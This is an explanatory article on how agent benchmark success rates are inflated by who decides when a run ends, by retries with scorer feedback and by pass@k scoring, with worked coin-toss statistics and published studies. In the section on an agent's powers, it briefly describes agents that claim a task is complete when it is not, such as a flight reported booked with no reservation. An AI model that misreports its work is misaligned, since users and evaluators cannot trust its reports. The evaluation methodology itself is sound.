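# How success rates are inflated when AI agents decide when an evaluation run ends

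## How an agent evaluation runs and who ends it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, receives the result, and acts again. An agent evaluation measures how often an agent succeeds at a set of tasks. Developers publish these success rates when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare agents and judge what the agents could do outside the test.

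In most agent evaluations, the agent decides when it has finished. This looks similar to a statistical problem called optional stopping, in which a researcher watches the data come in and stops when the results look good. Doing so can produce an impressive result even when there is no real effect. How similar the two situations are depends on what the agent sees while it works, how often it may submit something, and who checks the result.

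### One coding task, from instruction to score

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports in 12 popular Python projects. Inspect Evals' *SWE-bench Verified*, a public version of the benchmark, gives one of the reports as an example. It concerns an extension to Sphinx, a program that builds documentation from Python code. A setting in the extension controls how it lays out a function's parameters. The setting works for the ordinary parameter list but has no effect on the section headed "Other Parameters". The bug report shows the two relevant functions one under the other, so it is easy to see that only one of them checks the setting.

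A task is a single problem with fixed inputs and a fixed test of success. The harness is the software that runs the agent, enforces limits and submits the agent's work for scoring. In a bug-fixing task, it sends the model a one-line request to solve the issue, followed by the text of the bug report. According to Epoch AI, the model also gets the code as it stood before anyone fixed the bug. A maintainer of the project would start from the same material.

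A run is one attempt at the task, from the first instruction to the end (other authors call it an "episode" or "trajectory"). During the run, the agent might open the file, change the function, write a small test and try it. The submission is the work it hands in, which here is the changed code. The scorer then runs two groups of tests on the submission. The first group failed because of the bug and should now pass, and the second passed before the change and should still pass. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) points out that the agent never sees the benchmark's tests, so it has to judge from its own evidence whether the fix is complete.

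Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and a scorer a "grader". It also divides the harness into an evaluation harness, which conducts the test, and an agent harness, which lets a model act as an agent. A score always reflects the model and its agent harness together.

The success rate is the share of tasks or runs that count as solved. An agent that fixes 300 of the 500 bugs scores 60%. The same runs can give very different rates depending on what counts as solved. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) put agents through 47 simulated cases in which a patient needs help to get care, with three runs per case. Claude Opus 5 reached all the required outcomes in 81.6% of its runs. In 52.5% of its runs, it did so without breaking a procedural rule, such as the duty to get the patient's permission. It met this stricter standard in all three runs for 27.7%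 of the cases. Each figure is a fair success rate for the same 141 runs, as long as it is reported with the rule used to calculate it.

### Inside the loop

Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) evaluation software, and its standard agent is a function called react(). In the documentation page *ReAct Agent*, UK AISI recommends react() as the baseline for judging anything more elaborate.

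Suppose react() gets the Sphinx bug. The harness starts an isolated container with the old code in it and sends the model its instructions, which include calling a tool named submit() once it has completed the task. The model replies with reasoning and a tool call, such as a shell command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The model edits the function, sees the result of the edit and perhaps runs a test. With the default settings, nothing in the loop checks whether the work is any good, and the loop continues until the model calls submit(). Then the scorer runs.

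Models sometimes stop without calling submit(). They write that they are about to run a command but don't run it, or they mention submit() without calling it. UK AISI treats this as an oversight. By default, the harness replies with a stock message asking the model to continue, or to call submit() if it believes it has finished. Developers can change the message, add a function that ends the loop based on other criteria, or disable submit(). If submit() is disabled, a reply without a tool call ends the run, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*, the reference page for these options.

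The choice of stop rule can change how much work gets done. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, ran eight models on 12 short office and customer-support jobs. Under a rule that returned control to the user whenever a reply contained no tool call, 45.5% of runs stalled because the model talked when it should have acted. Under an alternative rule that relied on written progress markers, the models completed 13.0 percentage points fewer tasks. The two set-ups also gave the models different instructions, so the stop rule may not account for the whole gap.

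Inspect can also stop a model that goes on too long. It can cap the tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), the clock time, the number of messages or model calls, and the cost in dollars. It can also cap working time, which excludes most of the time spent waiting, for instance for a busy model server. A run that hits a cap stops early without an error, and the scorer judges whatever the model has produced, "nearly always" as incorrect, according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*. By default, a run also ends when the conversation fills the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

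Evaluators set quite different caps, even on the same benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, Chung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Motif 3*, a technical report on a new language model, allowed 250 steps and four hours per task. Cim and colleagues allowed Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna 100 steps. The teams used different harnesses, so their steps may not be equivalent, but readers who see only the two success rates would not know that the agents worked under different limits.

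### Who can end a run

In many benchmarks, a run ends when the agent says it is done or when it reaches a cap. *WorldLeague* (2026), which tests how well vision-language models handle physical tasks, reports how 480 runs ended. The agent ended 279 by declaring itself done, and the other 201 ended when the budget ran out. All 41 full successes were among the 279. This doesn't necessarily mean that the declaration helped, since an agent in trouble is also more likely to run out of budget. The other 238 runs that the agent ended fell short of full success, and 196 of them earned no credit.

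Harnesses also differ in what happens at the cap. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can design and run experiments, an agent that exhausts its budget gets one more turn, in which it can only submit. If it still doesn't submit, the scorer treats the run as an empty answer and keeps it in the data. Vasudevan and colleagues cap a run at 150 actions and likewise allow one last use of the tool that closes the case. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, apply a stricter rule to their simulated household-style agents and fail any run that reaches the step budget without a report. Under that rule, an agent that had already put the Sphinx fix in the code when time ran out would fail for not reporting it, even though a scorer that tests the code would pass the run.

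In some tests the environment ends the run. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) includes experiments on BabyAI-Text, a small simulated world described to the agent in plain text. The simulator stops the run as soon as the agent satisfies the instruction; otherwise, the run ends after 30 model calls. The agent doesn't have to recognise that it has finished, and it can't spoil a solved task by carrying on.

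In the customer-service benchmark *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a second language model plays the customer and ends the conversation by writing a stop marker. If it stops too soon, the agent looks worse than it is. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on another language model, describes a change to the simulated user's prompt that avoids failures from conversations cut short. The instructions in *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a later relative of *τ²-Bench*, tell the simulated customer not to stop after saying "yes, please do that", because the agent still needs a turn to do it.

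Finally, a run can end because the software fails. *Causal Discovery Bench* counts a failed connection between the harness and the model as a separate type of ending.

### What 17 agent frameworks do

Inspect is built for evaluation, but many agents run on general frameworks that companies also use to build products. Wang and colleagues surveyed 17 of these frameworks, which they picked by hand to cover the field. For each one, they recorded how the loop decides whether to continue and where the signal for that decision comes from. They fixed three possible answers beforehand: the framework's own code computes the decision, the loop reads something the model generated, or the framework offers both. Every entry needed a primary source, a verbatim quotation and an access date.

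In 13 of the 17 frameworks, a run normally stops on a signal from the model. In three, the framework's code decides when to stop. Wang and colleagues left the remaining one, CrewAI, unclassified because its documentation gives a cap on iterations but no rule for normal completion.

| What the loop reads in order to stop | Frameworks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A model reply with no tool call | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, LangGraph, LangChain, Vercel AI SDK, Agno | 6 |
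| A call to a special finishing tool | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT | 3 |
| A set phrase in the model's text | CAMEL, AutoGen | 2 |
| A model signal of undocumented type | MetaGPT, Mastra | 2 |
| State or a counter in the framework's own code | LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify, Semantic Kernel | 3 |
| Normal completion undocumented | CrewAI | 1 |

The table simplifies how these frameworks work. LangGraph, for example, is in the top row because its ready-made agent ends its run when it makes no more tool calls, but LangGraph also lets developers write the stopping condition in code. Many of the frameworks add a cap in case the main stopping condition is never met.

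The count suggests that model-controlled stopping is not unusual. It can't give a rate for the whole field, because the seventeen frameworks were hand-picked, and it isn't weighted by how many people use each one. Wang and colleagues also read the source code of five other products, including Home Assistant and the coding agent OpenHands, and found that all five check whether the model has called a tool.

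Not all of these stops are really decisions. When the loop ends on a reply without a tool call, a model that has lost track of the task ends the run in the same way as one that has solved it. OpenHands records both as "finished", which its code defines as having completed the current task, even though the program has a separate status for being stuck.

### Three powers

An agent may be able to control its own evaluation in up to three ways: by ending the run, by trying again, and by reporting that the task is complete. These are easy to confuse because a single call to submit() can involve all three.

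The survey covers only the agent's power to end the run. A harness can restrict this power. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) describes a design in which the agent can only propose to stop, and a separate program checks the proposal against the terms of the task and a log of the evidence.

An agent working on the Sphinx bug can revise its patch as often as the budget allows before it submits, and only the last version counts. Letting the agent submit again after the scorer has rejected a patch gives it a bigger advantage. react() allows one attempt by default, but a developer can raise the limit, and the agent then learns that its submission was wrong and can keep working.

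An agent can report that a task is complete when it isn't. In Anthropic's example, an agent tells a customer that the flight is booked, but what counts is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the design of Chen, Fang and colleagues, reporting completion is also the only way for the agent to end the run. Even when an agent can't end the run directly, its report can affect when the run ends. The simulated customer in *τ^τ-Bench* is supposed to leave once the agent has confirmed that everything is done, so a false confirmation could end the conversation just as a true one would.

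Agents normally have these powers, which do not by themselves bias a score. In the Sphinx run, for example, the agent gets one submission and can't see the tests. It chooses when to stop, but the scoring happens afterwards and does not depend on how confident the agent sounded. If the agent stops too early, it fails, and the failure is counted. Knowing when a fix is ready is also part of a programmer's job, and Cim and colleagues note that a score for the final patch combines this skill with the skill of writing the fix. The measured success rate rises above the true one only if something else also goes wrong, for instance if the evaluator counts only an agent's best submission or accepts its claim of success without checking.

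## Why choosing when to stop can raise a success rate

Coin tosses show how choosing when to stop can distort a success rate, because a fair coin's true rate is known to be 50%. Each toss represents one try at a task, and heads counts as a success. Someone watches the tosses, decides when to stop and reports the proportion of heads. If a fair coin seems to succeed 60% or 70% of the time, the excess must come from how the tosses were stopped or counted.

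### Fair games

A stopping time is the moment when a stopping rule ends the process, provided the rule uses only what has happened so far. "Stop at the first head" and "stop after ten tosses" both qualify. "Stop just before the first tail" doesn't, because following it requires knowing the next toss.

A martingale is a sequence of random quantities in which the expected next value, given everything so far, equals the current value. An expected value, written E, is an average over many repetitions. If a gambler bets £1 on each toss of a fair coin, their fortune is a martingale, because on average the next toss leaves it unchanged.

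The optional stopping theorem, which carries the name of the probabilist Joseph Doob, extends this from the next toss to the moment of stopping. If M₀ is the fortune at the start and M_T is the fortune at a stopping time T, then under certain conditions

E[M_T] = E[M₀].

So a gambler can't make a fair game profitable on average by choosing when to leave. In ProofWiki's *Doob's Optional Stopping Theorem*, any one of three conditions is enough:

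- The gambler always stops within some fixed number of rounds.
- The game is certain to end, and the size of the fortune never exceeds some random quantity with a finite average.
- The expected number of rounds is finite, and there is a limit to how much the fortune can change in one round.

Wald's identity, named after Abraham Wald, applies the same idea to counts of successes. Let p be the probability of success on each try, N the number of tries at the stop, and S the number of successes. Then

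E[S] = p × E[N].

This holds if the tries are independent, the decision to stop doesn't depend on future tries, and the expected number of tries is finite. The lecture notes *Optional Sampling Theorem* derive it from the number of successes so far minus p times the number of tries so far. This difference is a martingale that starts at zero, so its average when the run stops is also zero.

If S is the number of successes and N the number of attempts, the average success rate, E[S/N], can differ from the ratio of the averages, E[S]/E[N]. A fair coin produces half as many heads as tosses on average, whatever the stopping rule, but this doesn't determine the average proportion of heads. *Win Rates at First-Passage Times for Biased Simple Random Walks* (Bruss and Paindaveine, 2025) explains that optional stopping theorems control quantities such as total winnings but don't directly cover a ratio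 whose denominator also depends on the results.

### Two tries, worked by hand

Suppose a fair coin gets at most two tries, and the run stops at the first success. Only three runs are possible.

| Run | Probability | Successes | Tries | Proportion of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Failure, then success | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Failure, then failure | 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
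| Average over many runs | | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.625 |

An evaluator could calculate a success rate from these runs in several ways. The share of runs with any success is 0.75. The average of the proportions in the last column is 0.625. Pooling the runs, which means dividing total successes by total tries, gives 0.5, because a thousand runs produce about 750 successes in 1,500 tries.

Doob's theorem applies here because there are never more than two tries. A gambler who bet £1 on each try would win £1 half the time, break even a quarter of the time and lose £2 a quarter of the time, for an average gain of zero. Wald's identity also holds, because the average number of successes, 0.75, is half the average number of tries, 1.5.

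The 0.625 is too high because every run has the same weight in the average, regardless of how many tries it contains. The try in a one-try run therefore counts twice as much as each try in a two-try run. This raises the average because the one-try runs are the runs whose first try succeeded.

The 0.75 is high for a simpler reason: it is the chance of at least one success in two tries. That is a reasonable measure for someone who gets two tries and finds out whether the first one worked, but it overstates how often a single try succeeds. It is harder to think of a practical use for the 0.625.

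The same effect occurs with a biased coin. If each try succeeds with probability 0.3, the share of runs with at least one success is 0.51 and the average proportion is 0.405, but the pooled rate is still 0.3.

### Without a limit on tries

If each run continues until it succeeds, however long that takes, the share of runs with any success is 100%, even for a coin that almost never lands heads.

The average proportion takes a little more work. A run that ends on try n has one success in n tries, so its proportion is 1/n. The probability of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × p, for n − 1 failures followed by a success. Multiplying each proportion by its probability and adding them all up gives

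E[S/N] = p ln(1/p) / (1 − p),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, use this rule as their first example of a bias that stopping alone creates. For a fair coin, the formula gives 0.693. The exaggeration is relatively larger when success is rare:

| True success probability | Average proportion when stopping at the first success |
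|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.948 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.2 | 0.402 |
| 0.1 | 0.256 |

Collecting more runs doesn't remove the bias. An evaluator who averages the success proportions from a million runs will get a very precise estimate of 0.256 when the true success rate is 0.1.

Pooling does better, although it still inflates the success rate in small samples. Viana (2026), in *A Common Structure Behind Birth Stopping Rules*, analyses a puzzle in which each family has children until a girl is born, and boys and girls are equally likely. The expected proportion of boys in the whole population is slightly below one half. The expected number of boys divided by the expected number of children is exactly one half. If each child is a try and girls are the successes, Viana's formula gives an expected pooled success rate of 0.693 for one family, 0.525 for ten families and 0.5025 for a hundred. The inflation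 shrinks because the total number of tries, though it still depends on the results, varies less relative to its size as the number of families grows.

### Stopping in the lead

A gambler tossing a fair coin might stop as soon as heads outnumber tails. Half the time, this happens on the first toss, and the proportion of heads is 1. Otherwise the gambler keeps tossing until heads are one ahead, and the proportion is 2/3 after three tosses, 3/5 after five, 4/7 after seven and so on. The proportion is therefore 1 half the time and above 1/2 the rest of the time, so its average is more than 0.75.

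*Estimating π with a Coin* (Propp, 2026) proves that the average proportion of heads is exactly π/4, or about 0.785. The run can only stop after an odd number of tosses, 2k + 1, with k + 1 heads. Propp shows that the number of sequences in which heads first lead at that point is the k-th Catalan number. Multiplying each proportion of heads by its probability and adding the results gives a known series for half the arcsine of 1, which is π/4.

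The result also provides a slow way to estimate π. When Propp's result came out, Matt Parker applied the method to 10,000 coin flips he had recorded years earlier. The average proportion of heads was about 0.807, which gave an estimate of 3.2266.

Under this rule the gambler stops only when £1 ahead, so the average gain is £1, not the zero that Wald's identity would give. The identity fails because the expected number of tosses is infinite. The gambler is certain to get ahead eventually, but some runs fall far behind first and take an enormous time to recover. Doob's theorem doesn't apply either, because the game has no fixed last round, no suitable limit on the losses along the way and no finite average length. To be sure of the £1, the gambler would need unlimited time and unlimited credit.

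This failure doesn't explain the high proportion of heads. If the gambler must give up after three tosses, the average gain is exactly zero again, but the average proportion of heads is still high, at 2/3. If the coin instead lands heads 60% of the time and there is no limit on tosses, the expected number of tosses is only five, and Wald's identity correctly gives an average of three heads. But Bruss and Paindaveine's formula gives an average proportion of about 0.839 at the stop.

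The bias is smaller if the gambler waits for a larger lead. With a fair coin, Bayesian Spectacles' *A Transcendental Dance* gives an average proportion of 0.693 for a lead of two, 0.594 for a lead of five and 0.561 for a lead of eight. Bruss and Paindaveine prove that the average falls towards the coin's true rate as the required lead grows. A larger lead takes more tosses to reach, and a few lucky tosses matter less in a long series.

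### The best possible stopping rule

In the Chow-Robbins game, a player tosses a fair coin, stops at any time and receives the proportion of heads as a payment. The best strategy shows how far choosing when to stop can raise that proportion. Yuan-Shih Chow and Herbert Robbins analysed the game in 1965. According to *Exact Solution to the Chow-Robbins Game for Almost All n* (Elton, 2023), Breiman seems to have posed the problem a year earlier in connection with testing extrasensory perception. In such a test, a supposed psychic who could choose when to stop would look better than chance.

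Let V(h, t) be the expected payment, under the best play, for a player who has seen h heads and t tails. The player can stop and take h/(h + t), or toss again and move to one of two new positions with equal probability. The value of a position is therefore the better of these options:

V(h, t) = max { h/(h + t), ½V(h + 1, t) + ½V(h, t + 1) }.

If the number of tosses is limited, the player can find the best rule by working backwards from the last toss. With a limit of two tosses, stopping after a first head gives 1, while tossing again gives 1 or 0.5, an average of 0.75, so the player should stop. After a first tail, stopping gives 0 and tossing again gives 0.25 on average, so the player should continue. At the start, the game is worth the average of 1 and 0.25, which is 0.625. The best rule when there are only two tosses is to stop at the first success, as in the two-try example.

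A limit of three tosses raises the value to 0.667. Medina and Zeilberger (2009) calculated a value of 0.792 for a limit of 200 tosses in *An Experimental Mathematics Perspective on the Old, and Still Open, Question*. Their version of the game pays at least one half if the player reaches the limit.

Without a limit on the number of tosses, there is no last toss from which to work backwards. *Rigorous computer analysis of the Chow-Robbins game* (Häggström and Wästlund, 2012) instead starts at ten million tosses and sets lower and upper bounds on the value of playing on from there. The lower bound relies on the fact that a player can always get about one half by waiting for heads to draw level with tails. The upper bound assumes a player who knows every future toss and stops at the best moment. Working backwards from these bounds gives a value of about 0.79295 for the whole game. *On the S_n/n-Problem*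 (Christensen and Fischer, 2019) later used tighter bounds to calculate the value to nine decimal places, as 0.792953506.

The best rule isn't obvious even early in the game. With one head and no tails, the player should stop, because the payment can't get any higher. With two heads and one tail, stopping pays 0.6667, but continuing is worth slightly more, at least 0.6693. Medina and Zeilberger found that this advantage appears only if the game can last for 51 tosses or more. The player should stop with five heads and three tails or with nine heads and six tails, but continue with ten heads and seven tails. The decision at 16 heads and 12 tails is so close that Häggström and Wästlund had to extend their calculation from one million tosses to ten million to show that stopping is better. After many tosses, the player should stop when heads lead tails by roughly 0.84 times the square root of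 the number of tosses.

The best rule averages 0.793, only slightly more than the 0.785 from the simple rule of stopping when heads first lead. Stopping at a good moment therefore gives most of the available inflation without any calculation.

With a fair coin, no stopping rule for this game can raise the average proportion of heads above 0.793. Medina and Zeilberger also considered a player who only wants to reach a target, such as 60% heads, at some point in the first 200 tosses. This player has a 77.5% chance of success, compared with about 0.3% for someone who must make all 200 tosses before looking at the result. Researchers who repeat a significance test as their data grow raise their chance of a significant result in a similar way.

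### Which way the bias goes

Shin and colleagues found a general rule for the direction of the bias in multi-armed bandits, a standard model in which an experimenter repeatedly picks one of several sources of random rewards, like a gambler choosing among slot machines. With only one source, the model reduces to the coin example.

A stopping rule is called optimistic if raising the value of any one observation, with all the others unchanged, would never make the experiment stop later. Stopping at the first success is optimistic, and so is stopping when the average crosses a threshold set in advance. If the stopping rule is optimistic and the experimenter doesn't also use the results to decide which source to sample or report, the average at the stop is either unbiased or biased upwards. For data with upper and lower limits, such as successes and failures, this is true even if the expected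 number of tries is infinite.

When the expected number of tries is finite, Shin and colleagues also give a formula for the size of the bias:

bias = −Cov(S/N, N) / E[N].

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. In the two-try example, runs with a high proportion of successes tend to be short, so the covariance is negative, at −0.1875. Dividing this by the expected number of tries, 1.5, and changing the sign gives 0.125, the gap between 0.625 and 0.5.

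The formula also shows how stopping can lower a measured rate. Suppose someone again flips a fair coin at most twice, but stops at the first failure. The short runs now have the lowest success rates, and the average proportion of successes is 0.375. If the decision to stop doesn't depend on the results, for instance because the experimenter rolls a die after each try to decide whether to continue, there is no bias.

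Both biases can appear in the same experiment. Shin and colleagues simulated a test that draws observations in turn from two sources and stops early if the first is far enough ahead. Over 10,000 repetitions, the average for the first source was too high and the average for the second was too low, whether or not the first source was really better. A developer who compares two agents and stops when the new one is clearly ahead should likewise expect the new agent's score to be too high and the old one's too low.

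Besides the choice of when to stop, two other choices can bias a success rate. Picking the source with the best results and reporting its average pushes the figure up. Sampling more often from sources that are doing well pushes their averages down relative to the truth, because early luck affects how much more data each source gets. A source that starts with bad luck gets few further samples, so its average stays too low. A source that starts with good luck gets more samples, which pull its average back towards its true value. An experiment can combine all three choices, and the net bias can then go either way.

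### When an agent's choice inflates its score

In the coin examples, the person who decides whether to continue can see which tries succeeded, and the number of tries affects the reported rate. An agent that submits one patch for a bug normally can't see whether the patch will be scored as a success, and its run normally counts as one result however many edits it made. Even if the agent stops as soon as its own tests pass, it isn't stopping at the first success, because those tests don't determine the score.

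Suppose the evaluator fixes the number of runs in advance, an independent scorer judges the final state of each run once, and every run counts. The success rate is then the average of a fixed number of results. Shin and colleagues note that such an average is unbiased when the results are independent draws from the same distribution. If the runs cover a fixed set of different tasks, the rate is still an unbiased estimate of the agent's average chance of success on those tasks.

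As with the Sphinx patch, the success rate reflects the agent's judgement about when to stop. Even an agent that stopped at random would get an unbiased score, though presumably a low one. A step limit doesn't bias the score either, as long as the evaluator states the limit and counts the runs that reach it.

The success rate is inflated when the outcome, or the agent's own report of it, affects what the evaluator counts. For example, an agent might work on 100 bugs and fix 50 of them, judged by the first patch it submits for each.

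The number of tries an agent gets may depend on whether its earlier tries succeeded. Suppose half of an agent's patches work. If the agent learns from the harness which patches failed and gets a second attempt at those, and half of the new patches work, the score rises from 50% to 75%. This is a true success rate for an agent with access to the scorer, but a user without the scorer would still get a working patch only half the time.

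An evaluator may also use the outcome to choose which moment of a run to score. In ten of the failed runs, the code might have been correct for a while before the agent broke it again. An evaluator who scores the best version from each run, instead of the last one, will report a success rate of 60%. The agent didn't know which version was best, and a user wouldn't either.

The outcome can also affect which runs stay in the data. If 20 of the failed runs reached the step limit and the evaluator leaves them out, the score becomes 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. Evaluators make a similar mistake if they keep adding new runs until the success rate looks good. Each run is then like a coin toss in the Chow-Robbins game.

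Finally, the evaluator may let the agent report its own result. If the agent says it has fixed 90 of 100 bugs and nobody checks, the score is 90%. This error doesn't depend on when the run stops, since the agent could make the same claim after one step or a thousand. Running the agent on more bugs wouldn't reduce the error either, because it would only give a more precise estimate of how often the agent claims success.

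## Trying again until a submission is accepted

Some harnesses, including react() in Inspect, can let an agent submit work several times during one run. UK AISI gives the example of an agent that gets three attempts at a capture-the-flag challenge, a security puzzle in which the goal is to find a hidden string of text. Each time the agent calls submit(), the harness runs the task's scorer on the submission. The run ends when a submission scores 1.0 or the agent has used all its attempts. Developers can write their own message for wrong answers and vary it from one failure to the next, so the agent may learn more than that it was wrong.

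The run therefore stops at the first success, as in the two-try coin example. If the evaluator counts the run as solved no matter how many submissions failed first, the score is the chance that at least one submission succeeds.

Retries can also get into an evaluation by accident. Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, a public version of a set of hacking and programming challenges, has a maximum number of turns for each challenge, but the code passed this number to react() as the number of attempts. With a limit of 15 turns, an agent could have submitted 15 flags and learned after each one whether it was right, and the intended limit on turns had no effect. The developers corrected the error on 1 May 2026. Their changelog includes no estimate of how much the error changed the scores, and the effect probably varied by challenge. Extra submissions hardly help if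 the flag is a long random string. But in one challenge the flag is a list of three user names, so an agent that had found four candidates could have tried all four combinations.

### Any success or every success

3CB also gives the agent extra chances by design. Each challenge gets ten runs by default, may come in several wordings, and counts as solved if any run succeeds.

The usual name for this kind of measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then

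pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An agent that succeeds in only 10% of its runs has a pass@10 of about 65%.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the customer-service benchmark that preceded *τ²-Bench*, introduced a counterpart called pass^k. This is the probability that all k runs succeed:

pass^k = pᵏ.

Yao and colleagues argued that pass@k suits tasks such as writing code, where good tests can identify a solution that works. A company that uses an agent to serve customers needs it to succeed every time. If an agent has a 70% chance of success in each independent run, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds (pass@3) is 97.3%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 34.3%.

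Evaluators have to estimate both from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs on a task succeed, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, the standard estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Suppose an agent fixes the Sphinx bug in three of five runs. The five runs form ten pairs. One pair contains only failures and three contain only successes, so pass@2 is 0.9 and pass^2 is 0.3. The evaluator repeats this for each task and then averages the results.

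The chance of success over several tries has to be calculated for each problem before averaging, because some problems are much harder than others. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within ten tries. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, however often it tries.

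The gap between the two measures shows how inconsistent an agent is. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 0.542 and a pass^3 of 0.312 on one group of 48 tasks. It solved 15 tasks on all three attempts, 11 on only one or two, and 22 on none. On a different group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's two scores were equal, so it solved each task either every time or never.

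These estimates assume that every run starts afresh. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that they are valid only if earlier attempts leave the environment unchanged for later ones. Repeated submissions within one run don't start afresh, because the agent remembers its earlier answers and works on files it has already altered. The chance of success on the third submission may be higher or lower than on the first, so it has to be measured.

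An evaluator can also bias the success rate by plotting success against the number of tries, k, and then picking the most impressive point. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) shows that choosing k this way is safe only with error margins that hold for every k at once. The paper studies systems that draw k answers and keep the one a checker scores highest. For 100 questions and up to 64 answers each, 6,400 answers are enough to draw the curve. A standard design needs 192,000 answers to guarantee that every point is accurate to within about three percentage points, and the paper's method achieved this with 79,133.

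### Up to 999 submissions

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by UK AISI, measured what happens when agents can submit almost as often as they like. They ran six models, three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The main experiment used five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench 2.0, with 86 tasks on the command line
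- SWE-Bench Pro, with 100 software problems
- FrontierMath, with 12 difficult mathematics problems
- HealthBench Hard, with 100 medical conversations
- Humanity's Last Exam, with 100 expert-level questions from many subjects

They left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, since an agent that can keep answering will eventually guess the right option.

Each run could contain up to 999 submissions and use between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. After a submission, the harness prompted the agent to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. The agent couldn't declare itself finished, but the harness ended the run if a second language model judged that the agent had submitted the same answer three times in a row.

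Each model had five runs per task in each of two conditions. Without feedback, the agent saw only the message "Your answer has been saved", whether or not the answer was right. With feedback, the agent learned when a submission was wrong, and the run ended at the first correct one. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, the feedback was the number of points scored.

In both conditions, a run counted as solved if any of its submissions was correct. For HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if its best score was above a fixed threshold. The table gives the difference between the success rate when only the first submission counts and the rate when any submission counts, averaged over the six models.

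| Benchmark | Gain overall (points) | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| TerminalBench | 10.4 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 9.3 | 25.2 |

Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where the success rate rose from about a quarter to about a half over the course of a run. Without feedback, 98% of runs there ended because the agent kept giving the same answer. An agent that is told its answer is wrong has a reason to keep looking. Successful runs with feedback also took more submissions to reach the first correct answer than successful runs without it, which fits this explanation.

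The difference was smaller on the other benchmarks, and of these, only SWE-Bench Pro also showed a statistically significant effect of feedback on eventual success. Most of the gain came early. Agents achieved 90% of it within three or four submissions on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but needed 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. On TerminalBench, they reached 90% by the fifth submission with feedback and by the fourteenth without.

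The feedback on Humanity's Last Exam comes from the answer key. Someone who asks a model a question whose answer nobody knows can't give that feedback, so the 25.2 points are weak evidence of what that person would get.

### Credit in hindsight

The 9.3 points gained without feedback have this problem too. The agent never learned which answers were right, but the evaluation still used that information to score the run. Suppose an agent can't decide whether the answer to a question is 17 or 23 and submits first one and then the other. If either is right, the run counts as solved. A user given the same two answers would have no way to choose between them, and would pick the right one only half the time.

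Some of the gain is still real, because agents sometimes replace a wrong answer with a right one and keep it. Scoring only the final submission captures this improvement, while giving credit for any correct submission also counts correct answers that the agent later abandoned.

McFadyen and colleagues address this in a footnote, where they rescore the runs without feedback by the first or the last submission, which they call arguably more representative of real use. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then made it worse. They report no fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct fix kept it. That must refer to the last submission, since first submissions on SWE-Bench Pro scored 12.7 points lower than the best ones. The gain from repeated submissions on SWE-Bench Pro is therefore mostly real improvement, while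 more of the gain on HealthBench comes from the evaluator picking the best submission afterward. In a small pilot, a language model used to pick the best submission recovered much of the difference on some benchmarks. A system that included such a selector would earn that part of its score without relying on the evaluator's choice.

Separate runs raise the same issue. McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that had the same total number of tokens. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. With ten runs, the success rate rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench, but only from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. A user who ran the agent ten times would still have to find the good answer among the ten.

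Scorer errors can add to the inflation, because each submission is another chance for a wrong answer to pass. McFadyen and colleagues checked this for the two benchmarks that are scored by a language model. On Humanity's Last Exam, the scorer accepted one of 2,186 wrong submissions. Even if such errors were independent, ten tries would produce a false success about 0.5% of the time, far too little to explain the gains.

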